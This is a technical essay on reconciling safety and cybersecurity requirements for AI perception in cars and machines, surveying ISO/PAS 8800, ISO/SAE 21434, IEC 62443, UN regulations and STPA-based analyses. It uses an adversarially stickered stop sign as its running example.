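ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, applies to AI in any safety-related function of a production vehicle. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 for its functional insufficiencies. Its table of related publications and its headings do not indicate that it covers attacks specific to machine learning. The table lists five other documents but not ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. No clause or annex has cybersecurity in its title, although one annex contains a worked example of STPA, an analysis of unsafe control actions.

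A table of contents is weak evidence of what 160 pages of text cover, and people who discuss the text disagree about what it contains. The trade publication Automotive IQ, in *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, describes cybersecurity as one of the areas the document addresses. It mentions measures to protect both the algorithms and the car's communications, but only in general terms and without identifying a clause.

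Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) compared nine standards and regulations by the neural network weaknesses they cover in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They say ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning, and they list robustness testing among the measures it recommends. Their robustness category includes both ordinary disturbances and attacks, so a tick for robustness in their table does not show that a document covers attacks. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is the only one for which they specifically mention adversarial vulnerabilities.

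*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises how engineers derive requirements for an AI system under ISO/PAS 8800. They start from the functional requirements, the safety requirements that the vehicle-level team has allocated to the AI system, the definition of its possible inputs, its safety properties, the safety analyses, and any insufficiencies found in operation. The paper's list does not include a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) or a cybersecurity goal.

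A requirement to resist sticker attacks could still reach engineers as one of the allocated safety requirements. ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to vehicle-level work under other standards, so the team doing that work would have to notice the attack and pass a requirement down. Engineers following ISO/PAS 8800 would then have a detailed process for data, testing and monitoring, but without that requirement they may never consider an attacker.

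*AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), a presentation on standards then in preparation, gave the title of Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, a related specification for the safety of automated driving systems, as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI". In the published edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), the annex is called "Safety for artificial intelligence (AI)". The change at first looks like a deliberate retreat from security.

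ISO may simply have changed the title of Annex B to match ISO/PAS 8800, a safety document. It describes the annex as an application of that document to automated driving. The published edition also has a subclause on monitoring cybersecurity where it affects the safety of automated driving. The new title shows the emphasis, but it doesn't establish that ISO removed material on attacks.

### The reply that the TARA already covers it

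A security engineer might consider all this irrelevant, because safety standards leave attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, whose definitions fit the altered sign well. The standard defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions to realise a threat scenario, and a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour. Placing the sticker is a deliberate action, and the recogniser's sensitivity to certain patterns is a characteristic that leads to undesirable behaviour. The sign is not part of the car, but the recogniser is, and neither definition requires the attacker to touch the car or break into its network.

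People in the industry read it this way. An article from the engineering company HORIBA treats stickers on road signs as a vehicle cybersecurity problem and points out that attackers no longer need direct access to a vehicle to influence it. Pavlitska and colleagues mention work from 2023 that applied a TARA to an autonomous vehicle's perception system and included attacks on traffic signs.

Pavlitska and colleagues also carried out both a HARA and a TARA on one camera-based perception system for cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. One threat scenario in the TARA was an adversarial sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road. They rated the impact as high and the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. Together, these ratings gave a high risk. To treat the risk, they proposed adversarial training and other measures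 to make the model robust to physical changes.

Their HARA also covered attacks. One hazard was a misclassification caused by crafted inputs. It got the worst controllability rating because a highly automated car has no driver to take over. The matching safety goal was to make the perception models robust against adversarial manipulation. Including attacks in the HARA makes it less likely that the safety and security teams will each leave them to the other. It also takes ISO 26262 beyond its intended scope, because the standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions and its exposure rating does not fit an attacker.

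The exercise shows that a TARA can cover attacks on a learned component, though the ratings are the researchers' judgement and another team might rate the same attack differently. It also shows how easily a conflict can go unnoticed after both analyses are complete. The HARA produced a safety goal of reliable detection in diverse and unfamiliar conditions, and the TARA produced a recommendation for adversarial training, but the tables do not record that this training might make the goal harder to meet.

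ISO/SAE 21434 does cover the altered stop sign, at least in part. A carmaker that follows the standard properly should identify the attack, rate it and decide what to do about it. But the standard prescribes no particular technology, and engineers have to work out for themselves how large a sticker to allow for, how hard testers should search for a harmful pattern, and how much accuracy they may give up.

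The example rating method that considers only the attacker's means of access has no category that quite fits someone who puts a sticker on a road sign and leaves before the car arrives.

Two companion documents may fill in part of this. According to HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), PAS 8475 covers cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how broad and deep the security work on a component should be, somewhat as the ASIL does for safety. It also covers a related measure that helps engineers specify the controls that reduce an identified risk. TR 8477, a technical report on verification and validation, responds to requirements in ISO/SAE 21434 that HORIBA MIRA calls "very high-level", and it will be informative only.

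Sabaliauskaite and colleagues describe BSI's *PAS 11281* (2018), a British code of practice, as recommendations for managing security risks that could compromise the safety of connected vehicles. It includes annexes on risk assessment and on safety cases, but carmakers are not required to follow it.

### Industrial machines

Factories and process plants follow other standards, including IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which ISO 26262 adapts for road vehicles. Unlike under ISO 26262, engineers following IEC 61508 have to consider malevolent or unauthorised action in the hazard analysis, alongside faults and foreseeable misuse. If such action is reasonably foreseeable, they should carry out a security threat analysis.

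For security, engineers can use IEC 62443, a series of standards on the cybersecurity of industrial control systems. Its part on system requirements, IEC 62443-3-3, comes close to a rule for deciding conflicts because it gives safety and availability priority by default. Security measures must not adversely affect the essential functions of a high-availability control system, including those that protect people, unless a risk assessment supports the measure. For instance, a system must not lock an account that an essential function needs, even after too many wrong password attempts.

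The rule works well for passwords and firewalls, which are separate from the functions they might disturb, but it is harder to apply to a learned component. Suppose a camera-based detector stops a press when a person reaches into it, and adversarial training causes the detector to miss more people in normal operation. The rule seems to forbid the training because it adversely affects an essential function, but the training also keeps that function working during an attack. The engineers still have to compare the two risks, and whoever wants the more robust model has to justify it.

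IEC TR 63069, a technical report on using the two sets of standards together, offers three principles:

- Security measures should protect safety systems against attack, and engineers may then assess the safety functions on the assumption that this protection is effective.
- Safety measures should not weaken security.
- Safety and security measures should be compatible, so that neither interferes with the other.

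The last of these describes the desired result but not what to do when it can't be achieved. The assumption in the first is sensible for a controller behind a locked door and a firewall. It is harder to defend for a camera facing a space where anyone can hold up a printed pattern, because the protection would have to come largely from the model whose safety the engineers are assessing.

Learned components have their own guidance in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI and functional safety for all industries. It sorts uses of AI by their role in a safety function, and AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can be applied to them. It also treats resilience to adversarial and intentionally malicious inputs as a safety topic. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts several parts of the report for cars. ISO names those on safety properties, virtual and physical testing, development frameworks and redundant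 architectures.

### What the law requires

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer makes them compulsory. The main law on attacks against cars is UN Regulation 155. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer needs a system for managing cybersecurity before it can obtain type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues explain that ISO/SAE 21434 appeared in 2021 to help put the regulation into practice, and that the EU has made the regulation part of its own vehicle safety law.

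The regulation requires a manufacturer to assess the risks from the threats listed in an annex and from any other relevant threat. A company whose car brakes for stop signs therefore could not leave out stickers on the signs merely because the annex doesn't describe them. The regulation supports the view that attacks on perception belong in the TARA, but it sets no figure for robustness and no rule for weighing it against accuracy.

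Regulations on automated driving connect the two subjects more directly. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires compliance with Regulation 155 and consideration of "cyber-attacks having an impact on the safety of the vehicle" (quoted by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues). In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulators adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems. It relies heavily on a safety case, an argument with evidence that the manufacturer submits to the authorities, who can then ask how the manufacturer chose between two models. The new regulation covers only systems that do all of the driving for at least part of a trip, so it does not apply to the stop-sign car if the driver remains in charge.

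Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to naming both sides of the conflict. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The robustness requirement covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while the cybersecurity requirement covers inputs designed to make a model fail. The article does not rank the three qualities or define an appropriate level for any of them.

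Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, however. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to vehicles that need EU type approval. The European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules on AI under the vehicle laws, so Article 15 may influence cars later. Pavlitska and colleagues overlook this indirect route when they list autonomous driving among the high-risk applications for which the Act mandates robustness.

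The Act, as the EU passed it in 2024, puts machinery in the other group, where Article 15 applies in full if the AI is a safety component and the machine needs an independent conformity assessment. Article 15 could therefore cover the detector on the press, although it does not cover the recogniser in the car. It was originally due to apply to such products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

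Where the article does apply, companies will depend on technical standards to define "robustness". *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a robustness requirement is too vague unless it names the disturbances the system must withstand. The paper notes that one AI quality standard lists adversarial data together with biased data, invalid data, external interference and environmental conditions. A manufacturer could test a detector thoroughly against dust and poor light and call it robust, even though a printed pattern defeats it.

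### Revisions under way

Several of these documents are about to change:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262, management volume (2018) | Marked for revision in July 2024 |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Marked for revision in October 2025; new edition at an early stage |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Marked for revision |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Current; five-yearly review due in 2026 |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Current |
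| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Successor planned as a technical specification |

The successor to ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Unlike a technical report, which only informs, a technical specification can contain requirements. Simkin mentioned the planned change in 2023, before the report itself had come out.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", a format that ISO uses to publish guidance quickly and that can stay in force for at most six years. ISO has to turn it into something more permanent or withdraw it by the end of 2030, and already lists it as due for revision.

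One ISO subcommittee is responsible for ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and it wrote ISO/SAE 21434 jointly with an SAE committee. It could therefore add the missing link between the AI specification and the TARA without negotiating with an unrelated organisation. ISO allows up to three years for a normal project, so the next ISO 21448 would probably appear in about 2028. Until the link is added, carmakers have to make it themselves.

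## Finding conflicts with STPA, STPA-Sec and related analyses

Safety and security teams can easily miss conflicts between their requirements when each team does its own analysis, so some engineers analyse safety and security together in a single model of the system.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is widely used for this. Its users look for commands that would be dangerous in a given situation, rather than for parts that might break. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains why with examples of losses in which nothing broke. In one, a car rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device disabled rental cars on a ferry because the ferry moved them with their engines off. They could not be driven off at the port, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.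 The device had worked as designed, so a search for failed components would have found nothing.

According to Leveson and Thomas, in comparative studies STPA found every cause that older techniques such as fault trees found, and many more, in less time. They helped create the method, so their assessment is not neutral, but the ferry case shows the kind of cause they mean.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

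The first step is to name the losses and hazards. A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, which can include a data leak as well as an injury. For the stop-sign car, it is enough to list injury and damage to property. As in a HARA, hazards are states that can lead to these losses, and two of them matter here:

- **H-1:** The car enters a junction where it should have stopped.
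- **H-2:** The car brakes hard where nothing requires it.

Hazards must be states that the designers can control. An aircraft damaged by bad weather is a hazard in this sense, but the weather itself is not. Likewise, an altered stop sign is not a hazard, because the carmaker does not control it. The engineers then invert each hazard to get a constraint, so H-1 becomes "The car must stop wherever a stop sign requires it."

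In the second step, the engineers draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. In the stop-sign example, the driver is at the top, the braking controller below, and the brakes at the bottom. Each controller has a process model, which is its information about the current state of what it controls and its surroundings. The braking controller's process model includes whether there is a stop sign ahead.

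Just drawing the diagram can expose some conflicts. Leveson and Thomas mention designs in which several controllers can send conflicting commands to the same component, with nothing to detect or resolve the conflict. They also advise engineers to check the controllers' responsibilities for conflicts and gaps. In the stop-sign car, the driver might press the accelerator while the controller commands the brakes, and somebody has to decide which command prevails.

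The conflict between accuracy and robustness does not show up in this way, because it concerns one recogniser and that recogniser is not yet in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas leave out sensors until the last step to keep the diagram manageable. At this stage, a single arrow marked "stop sign ahead" leads to the controller.

### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to find the situations in which each command would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways, and Leveson and Thomas say the list is provably complete.

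| Type | Example for the braking command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The controller does not command braking when the car approaches a stop sign | H-1 |
| Given when it should not be | The controller commands hard braking on a clear road with no stop sign | H-2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller commands braking too late for the car to stop before the junction | H-1 |
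| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller releases the brakes before the car has stopped | H-1 |

The description has to give the true situation, not the controller's information about it. "The controller does not command braking because it has registered no sign" would be wrong at this step because it includes a cause. This rule keeps the first three steps the same for accidents and attacks. For example, the missing command in the first row is equally dangerous whether low sun or a sticker caused it.

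Engineers again invert each entry to get a constraint on the controller. The first row gives "The controller must command braking when the car approaches a stop sign."

### Why the brake command is missing

The engineers first consider causes in the fourth step, when they write loss scenarios. They work backwards from an unsafe control action. The controller may have broken down, its program may be wrong, or its process model may not match reality. If the process model is wrong, the engineers also have to explain what was wrong with the feedback. They add the camera and the recogniser to the diagram only at this step.

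Leveson and Thomas work through a similar case for an aircraft whose automatic brakes should come on after landing. The brakes stay off because the controller has received no sign that the aircraft has touched down. An ordinary explanation is that the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and barely turning. To cover security, the analysts ask one more question, which is how an adversary could affect the same information. The adversary might fake the wheel-speed signal or cut the power to the sensors.

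For the missing brake command at a stop sign, the same procedure gives two scenarios:

- **Ordinary error:** The car approaches a stop sign in low sun. The glare is more than the camera can handle, so the recogniser reports no sign and the controller does not command braking.
- **Altered sign:** The car approaches a stop sign on which somebody has placed a sticker designed to prevent detection. The recogniser reports no sign and the controller does not command braking.

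Inverting these gives two constraints on the same trained model. The recogniser must report stop signs in ordinary driving, including in low sun, and it must report stop signs that an attacker has put stickers on.

An analyst could easily overlook the second scenario. The handbook suggests considering whether an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or disclose feedback. These terms fit network messages better than a sticker, which alters the object in front of the camera without tampering with any signal inside the car. The quality of this step depends on who takes part. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers look for gaps.

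### Deliberate causes and physical components

STPA-Sec is the security version of STPA. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) moved the focus of security analysis from threats to the structure that allows a system to become vulnerable. STPA-Sec follows nearly the same steps as STPA, but analysts identify vulnerabilities instead of hazards and include deliberate causes in the scenarios. One argument for starting from vulnerabilities is that new threats keep appearing, and many of them may exploit the same vulnerability. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) compares this approach to reinforcing the walls of a castle whoever the enemy is.

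STPA-Sec removes an awkward boundary between the standards. A football fan's sticker and an attacker's identical one fall under different standards, but both lead to the same missing brake command in the analysis. Intent still matters in testing, because only the attacker looks for the most harmful sticker.

Yu and colleagues also cite other researchers who found that STPA-Sec gives little guidance on deliberate scenarios, leaves out data exchange that is not directly part of controlling the process, and does not cover properties such as confidentiality. Confidentiality can matter even for safety. Copying the recogniser's weights changes no brake command, but it makes a sticker that fools the recogniser much easier to compute.

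Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues (2017), in *STPA-SafeSec*, combined the safety and security versions in one method. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the method adds security constraints and maps the abstract control structure onto real components. In the stop-sign car, the arrow marked "stop sign ahead" then becomes a chain of physical things, each of which can go wrong by accident or through an attack:

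| Part of the chain | Ordinary cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sign at the roadside | A branch hides part of it | Somebody adds a sticker |
| Camera | Dirt covers the lens | Somebody shines a laser into it |
| Cable to the processor | A connector comes loose | An added device sends old pictures |
| File with the model's weights | A memory fault corrupts it | An intruder replaces it |

Laying out the chain shows where each defence would go. For the cable, engineers can fit a better connector against accidents and an authentication code against attackers, and the connector doesn't interfere with the code. But the car company cannot prune the branch or guard the sign, so it has to handle both of the first row's causes further along the chain, most obviously in the recogniser. There, training on half-hidden signs and training on stickered signs change the same weights.

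A team could use this as a rough screen by listing every component that must meet both a safety and a security constraint. Many of the potential conflicts this identifies would turn out to be harmless.

In *Mission Aware*, Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues (2017) built a more elaborate version of such a map for a military reconnaissance drone. They linked the mission's requirements to the drone's functions and the functions to its components, then searched public databases for known attacks on those components. An analyst can follow the links from an attack to the requirements it threatens. To find conflicts, the analyst would also need links from each defence to the requirements it might harm.

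### Where the conflict appears

A first pass through the four steps does not show that the recogniser's two constraints conflict. The first three steps do not include the recogniser. The fourth produces both constraints, but they appear compatible because each prevents the same missing command and the same hazard. Engineers who trace them back through the documents find that both support the goal of stopping at the sign.

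The conflict can emerge on a second pass, once there is a design to analyse. Leveson and Thomas want engineers to repeat the analysis as the design develops and to examine every planned change for new hazards. If the security team proposes adversarial training, the engineers return to the missing brake command and look for new causes. They may then write a third scenario, in which the recogniser misses an ordinary sign because its developers trained it to resist stickers. They would then have documented a security measure as a cause of a safety hazard.

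But someone can write that scenario only if they already know or suspect that adversarial training can reduce accuracy. STPA gives the engineers an occasion to raise the point and a place to record it, but they have to learn of it from another source.

The scope of an analysis can also hide a conflict. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis*, studied the system that reads fault codes from a car and updates its software. They found 17 insecure behaviours and 23 loss scenarios. One of the behaviours was that the check on incoming data takes too long, either because an attacker has altered the checking program or because an attacker is using up the computer's capacity. The check could also be slow simply because it is thorough, which would be a typical conflict between security and timing. They didn't list this cause because they considered only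 security and assumed that the system works properly unless somebody disturbs it.

### Comparing constraints in pairs

Other researchers have made the search for conflicts a separate step. In *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems*, Fockel, Schubert and colleagues from a Fraunhofer institute and BMW argue that carmakers need methods that cover both safety and security and identify conflicts and synergies between them.

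*Integrated Safety and Security Analysis Using STPA and NIST SP800-30* (Pereira, Hirata and Pagliares, 2016) presents a combined safety and security analysis for the embedded computers in aircraft, developed in a project that involved the manufacturers Embraer and Saab. The analysis derives safety constraints with STPA and security constraints with NIST SP 800-30, a US government guide to assessing risks from cyber threats, and then identifies the relationships between the two sets. *Towards Combined Safety and Security Constraints Analysis* (Pereira, Hirata and colleagues, 2017) extends the approach. According to a later summary in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026), it includes automatic analysis of constraints in pairs to detect conflicts.

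Comparing each safety constraint with each security constraint makes the search systematic and ensures that somebody considers combinations neither team would have thought of. With 40 safety constraints and 30 security constraints, there are 1,200 pairs, which is too many to go through in a meeting but few for a computer to process.

Comparing constraints in pairs can miss conflicts. The braking system described earlier must respond within 20 milliseconds and already uses 17. Suppose authentication and encryption each add 2 milliseconds. Either one alone fits within the limit, so comparing each with the limit shows no conflict, but with both the response takes 21 milliseconds. The engineers would have to compare all three constraints together to notice the conflict.

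The recogniser's two constraints call for the same output, so comparing their wording reveals no contradiction. A computer could flag the pair only if somebody had also given it the fact that the usual way of making a model resist stickers can make the model miss ordinary signs more often.

Pekaric and colleagues also object that the method of Pereira and colleagues requires engineers to know the major risks at design time. Pereira and colleagues hold that identifying these risks takes little effort, but Pekaric and colleagues think this underestimates how well engineers must first understand the system and its surroundings. The objection has some force for learned components, because their weaknesses often appear only in testing.

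### Failures and attacks in one diagram

A separate family of methods builds on fault trees, which safety engineers have used for decades. A fault tree has an unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below. Under an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough to produce the event above, while under an AND gate all of them must occur. An attack tree has the same form, with an attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. An attack-fault tree combines the two, so that an attack can appear as one cause of a fault.

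Pekaric and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that crashes into a person. The crash happens if a rotor is damaged or if the drone's flight path gets out of control. The flight path gets out of control because of a miscalculation or because messages to the drone get lost. To make messages get lost, an attacker has to identify the right components and then flood them with traffic. The probabilities in the example are 0.7 for the rotor, 0.2 for the miscalculation, and 0.1 and 0.8 for the two attack steps. (They are only there to show the method; nobody would fly a drone with such a rotor.) If the events are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and

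P(crash) = 1 − (1 − 0.7)(1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.78

Without the attack, the result would be 0.76, so a single tree shows how much an attack adds to a hazard that also has ordinary causes.

Boolean-logic-driven Markov processes add time to such trees. Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou used them in 2010 to model the four relations between safety and security. The events at the bottom of the diagram are small processes that move from one state to another, such as from "working" to "failed", at given average rates. Triggers connect them, so that one process can start only when another has reached a certain state. In the stop-sign case, the attacker has to find a pattern that works before anyone can begin to put it on signs, and an ordinary AND gate doesn't capture this order.

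Large trees of this kind are laborious to draw by hand. SAFT-GT, a toolchain built by Pekaric and colleagues, produces attack-fault trees partly automatically while a system is running. Safety experts still draw the fault trees and mark the events that an attacker could cause. The toolchain then identifies which components exchange data, lists the software packages they use, and looks up those packages in public databases of known vulnerabilities. It builds attack trees from the results, attaches them to the fault trees, and calculates the average time until the unwanted event occurs.

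For this calculation, SAFT-GT needs a rate for each attack. It takes a published forecast, p, of the probability that somebody will exploit the vulnerability, and assumes that this probability applies to a period of 30 days. The rate is then

λ = −ln(1 − p) / 30 days

With a forecast of 0.1, the rate is about 0.0035 per day, and the average time to a successful attack is about 285 days.

Pekaric and colleagues tried the toolchain on a laboratory drone whose software had 21 communicating components. The toolchain found 77 known vulnerabilities relevant to the hazards. The largest of the three fault trees, for injury to a person, grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. A full run took about 15 minutes, mostly spent searching the database and listing the software packages.

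They also presented the approach to seven experts in a two-hour workshop. Six rated it relevant or very relevant overall. One said it was applicable in practice, and the other six were neutral. All seven were researchers with more experience in safety than in security, and none tried the toolchain. The ratings are encouraging for the idea but give little evidence about whether a company could use it.

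One of the experts was sceptical about relying on the calculated figures, and researchers disagree about such calculations more widely. Some hold that no single probability can describe both random failures and deliberate attacks, while others think attack probabilities can be used in calculations just as failure probabilities are. Pekaric and colleagues take a middle position, using the average time only to compare configurations of the same system and not as a prediction. This is more defensible, but the comparison can still be wrong if the forecasts are too high for some vulnerabilities and too low for others.

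The databases would help little with the stop-sign car because they list flaws in particular versions of software, and a sticker exploits no such flaw. During the workshop, one expert pointed out that the analysis would have to shift to attacks through the sensors if a system had no network connections. Engineers can add such attacks by hand, but another expert thought this gave up much of the benefit of automation.

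If the engineers do add the sticker attack, their tree has two branches under "the recogniser misses the sign", one for ordinary driving and one for attacks. Adversarial training makes the first branch more likely and the second less likely. The tree for a single design does not show this conflict, because it does not link the two probabilities. The engineers would see it by calculating the tree for each candidate model and comparing the branches, which they can do only after training and testing both models.

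### Learned perception and the training process

Engineers who apply STPA to learned perception run into trouble at the fourth step. Leveson and Thomas require a scenario with bad feedback to explain why the feedback was bad, because engineers cannot prevent what they don't understand. For the aircraft, the explanation is that wheels slide on a wet runway. For a recogniser, it may be vaguer. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists biased or incomplete training data, unpredictable reactions to new events, and inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs as typical weaknesses. An engineer who writes "the training data contained too few signs in low sun" can collect more pictures, but "the model gave different answers for two nearly identical pictures" describes the problem without explaining it.

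Carmakers can follow the STPA example in an annex to ISO/PAS 8800. STPA's control loop suits a learned component reasonably well because it already covers the case where a sensor cannot supply the information the controller needs.

The method can also cover the people who build the component. Leveson and Thomas draw control structures for whole industries, with one branch for a product's development and another for its operation. In the development branch of the stop-sign project, the developers are the controllers, the model is what they control, and test results are the feedback. Adversarial training then becomes a control action, and the engineers can look for situations in which it is unsafe:

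- The developers do not use adversarial training when attackers can put stickers on signs.
- The developers use adversarial training when it makes the recogniser miss more than 1 ordinary sign in 1,000.

For most commands, giving the command and withholding it are unsafe in different situations that never overlap. It is unsafe not to brake for a stop sign and unsafe to brake hard on a clear road, but the car is never in both situations at once. The developers of the stop-sign recogniser do face both kinds of situation at once when they decide whether to use adversarial training. Omitting it is unsafe because attackers can reach the signs, and using it is unsafe because the adversarially trained model misses 1 ordinary sign in 400. Analysts can see this conflict at the third step, before writing any loss scenarios.

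This is the clearest view of the conflict that STPA offers. To get it, the engineers have to include the training process in the control structure, which an analysis of the car alone would leave out. They also need the figure of 1 in 400, which came from a test.

### The objection that STPA gives no numbers

Engineers who are used to fault trees often object that an STPA contains no probabilities. Pekaric and colleagues make the related point that Pereira and colleagues treat safety as a matter of control rather than reliability (how likely the system is to break down unexpectedly).

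The method's creators left probabilities out on purpose. Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* that neither safety nor security is the same as reliability. The handbook adds the practical reasons that nobody knows the probability of a hazard before there is a detailed design, past data do not help if the new system is very different, and software does not fail at random as a worn part does. People are also bad at judging how likely rare events are. Leveson and Thomas report projects in which engineers dismissed a hazard early on as extremely unlikely, but STPA later revealed plausible ways for it to happen.

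It is sound to decide which attacks to consider without first estimating how likely they are. An engineer who had to make that estimate for a sticker attack might put it close to zero and stop there. In STPA, the attack stays in the analysis because it could happen and could kill someone.

The reply is less convincing when the engineers have to establish whether two constraints conflict. STPA constraints are typically absolute, as in "the recogniser must report stop signs." No trained model reports every stop sign, so the engineers could not meet even this safety constraint as written and have to put a number on it. Leveson and Thomas leave a placeholder for such numbers, as in their requirement that an aircraft's brakes come on "within TBD seconds" of touchdown (TBD means "to be determined").

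For the recogniser, whether the requirements conflict depends on the value that replaces the placeholder. The adversarially trained model fails only because the safety limit is 1 missed sign in 1,000. If the safety team had set the limit at 1 in 300, the same model would meet both requirements, even though the losses, hazards, control structure and scenarios would be unchanged. The engineers cannot get the limits from their other analyses either, because a HARA ends in an ASIL and a TARA in a risk value, and neither is a number of missed signs.

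## Settling a conflict by redesign, priority or comparison of risks

Engineers can settle a conflict in five main ways. They can redesign the system to meet both requirements, apply the requirements in different operating modes, follow a fixed priority, relax one requirement and add protection elsewhere, or compare the two risks and accept the remaining risk. The brake message from earlier is a good test of all five. The brakes must respond within 20 milliseconds, but the existing parts take 17 and authentication adds 5, for a total of 22.

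### Redesign

A successful redesign removes the conflict, so nobody has to decide which requirement matters more. For the brake message, engineers could buy a chip that checks the code in 3 milliseconds, or save 2 milliseconds elsewhere between the pedal and the brakes.

Occasionally one measure serves both safety and security. Skoglund, Warg and Sangchoolie (2018), in *In Search of Synergies in a Multi-Concern Development Lifecycle*, looked for such measures while studying a positioning unit for automated cars. The only one they found was encryption, which keeps data confidential and can also protect it against accidental corruption. But encryption is also the usual example of a security measure that slows down a safety function, so it helps safety only if the function can tolerate the delay.

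Redesign is often expensive because it comes late. Johnson and Kelly (2019) observe in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that when safety and security teams work apart, they discover the effects of a conflict late in the project, when changes cost more. A redesign can also bring new problems. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* that a design that is safe and secure on paper can lose either property when engineers work out the details. The faster chip therefore has to go through the safety and security analyses again.

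### Separation by operating mode

Two requirements can be compatible if they never apply at the same moment, like the requirements to lock a parked car and unlock a crashed one. Similarly, a mechanic may need to operate a car's brakes from a laptop, but the same command would be dangerous on a motorway. The designers can have the brake controller accept laptop commands only when the car is standing still.

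Gleirscher and colleagues describe a more elaborate scheme for a factory cell in which a robot does spot welding. The robot stands between a welding machine and a hand-over area, where an operator exchanges workpieces. The conflict is between safety and production, but the method is the same. The cell changes mode according to where the operator is:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Operator and robot are both using the hand-over area | The robot stops until the operator has left |
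| Operator approaches the hand-over area while the robot is elsewhere | If the robot is bringing a workpiece there, it limits its power and force |
| Operator enters the cell while the robot is moving or welding is under way | The welding machine switches off and the robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance |
| Operator is close to the welding spot while the robot is working and welding is under way | The welding machine switches off and the robot stops |

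In the last two cases, normal work resumes only after the operator has left and acknowledged a notification.

Such a scheme depends on detecting the right mode. An attacker who can forge a car's speed signal can make a moving car appear parked, and the brake controller will then accept commands from a laptop while the car is on the motorway. Gleirscher and colleagues cite a classification of attacks on robots that includes changing the robot state shown to the operator, which can lead to injuries. For example, an operator who sees "stopped" on the screen may walk up to a robot that is still moving.

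Some conflicts can't be resolved neatly by setting different requirements for different modes. For example, engineers could skip authentication for emergency braking, where milliseconds matter most, and keep it for gentle braking, but attackers would then label their forged commands as emergencies.

### A fixed priority

The simplest rule puts safety first. For the brake message, the 20-millisecond limit would stand and the security team would have to manage without authentication. A fixed priority is quick and predictable, which is valuable when there is no time to deliberate. Gleirscher and colleagues warn of "deadly conflicts" around industrial robots, such as access controls that block data needed to keep people safe. Under a safety-first rule, the system would release the data.

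The "safety first" rule works less well when both requirements protect lives. Brakes that accept unauthenticated commands also accept forged ones, which can cause a crash. The rule does not settle whether a late response or a forged command is more dangerous. Even when it gives an answer, it does not account for the size of the risks. Applied strictly, it would rule out a measure that delays the brakes by a millisecond but prevents an attack on every car of the model.

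Safety engineering is a fairly mature discipline and often takes precedence in safety-critical projects. Johnson and Kelly argue that this leads engineers to oversimplify security. In their view, applying existing safety techniques is not enough when a problem involves intelligent opponents.

### Defence in depth

Safety and security engineers already use overlapping layers of protection so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis propose using such layers to settle conflicts. One side's requirement is met, and the other side adds a layer to compensate for what it has lost. They assume that no system can be completely safe or completely secure, so each side must accept some hazards or vulnerabilities anyway.

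On the brake network, the security team might give up authentication and put a gateway between the brakes and every internet-connected part of the car. The gateway would pass only a short list of permitted messages, and a monitor would raise an alarm at unusual traffic. If the safety team instead accepted a response time of 22 milliseconds, it could make up for the delay by having the car stay slightly farther behind the vehicle ahead.

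It is hard to know how much a layer compensates for. Suppose the gateway and the monitor each miss 1 attack in 100. If they fail independently, only 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both. Assuming independence can be reasonable for accidents, but an attacker will look for a flaw that defeats both layers, such as a bug in shared software. Menon and Vidalis did not test their proposal on a real system.

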